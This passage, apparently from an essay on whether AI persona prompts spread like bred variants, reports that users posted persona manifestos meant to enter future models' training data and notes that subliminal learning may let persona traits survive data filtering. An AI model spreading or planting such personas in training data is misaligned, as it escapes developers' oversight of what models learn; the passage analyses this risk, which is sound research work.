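Persona prompts fall between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. By Boudry's reasoning about medieval farmers, thousands of users who choose which prompts to copy are still breeders. But a farmer can usually judge a crop by its yield, whereas a user who believes that a persona is conscious may misjudge what the prompt does. No single operator can recall the copies either. OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, but people can save a prompt in a text file and try it on the next model.

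The routes could also combine. Lopez reports that many of the manifestos users posted for their personas were explicitly meant to enter the training data of future models. A later model might then produce such a persona without anyone pasting a seed. Developers can filter out posts that openly discuss spirals, though subliminal learning suggests that this may not remove every trace of the persona. That risk is probably small for scattered posts, because they would form a tiny part of a training set, whereas Feng and colleagues' strongest results came from student models trained entirely on one teacher's output.

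Showing that chatbot variants keep being copied without human choice would require tracking lines of copies over several rounds. Changes would have to pass from one copy to the next, and some lines would have to outgrow others while nobody chooses, hosts or reposts them.
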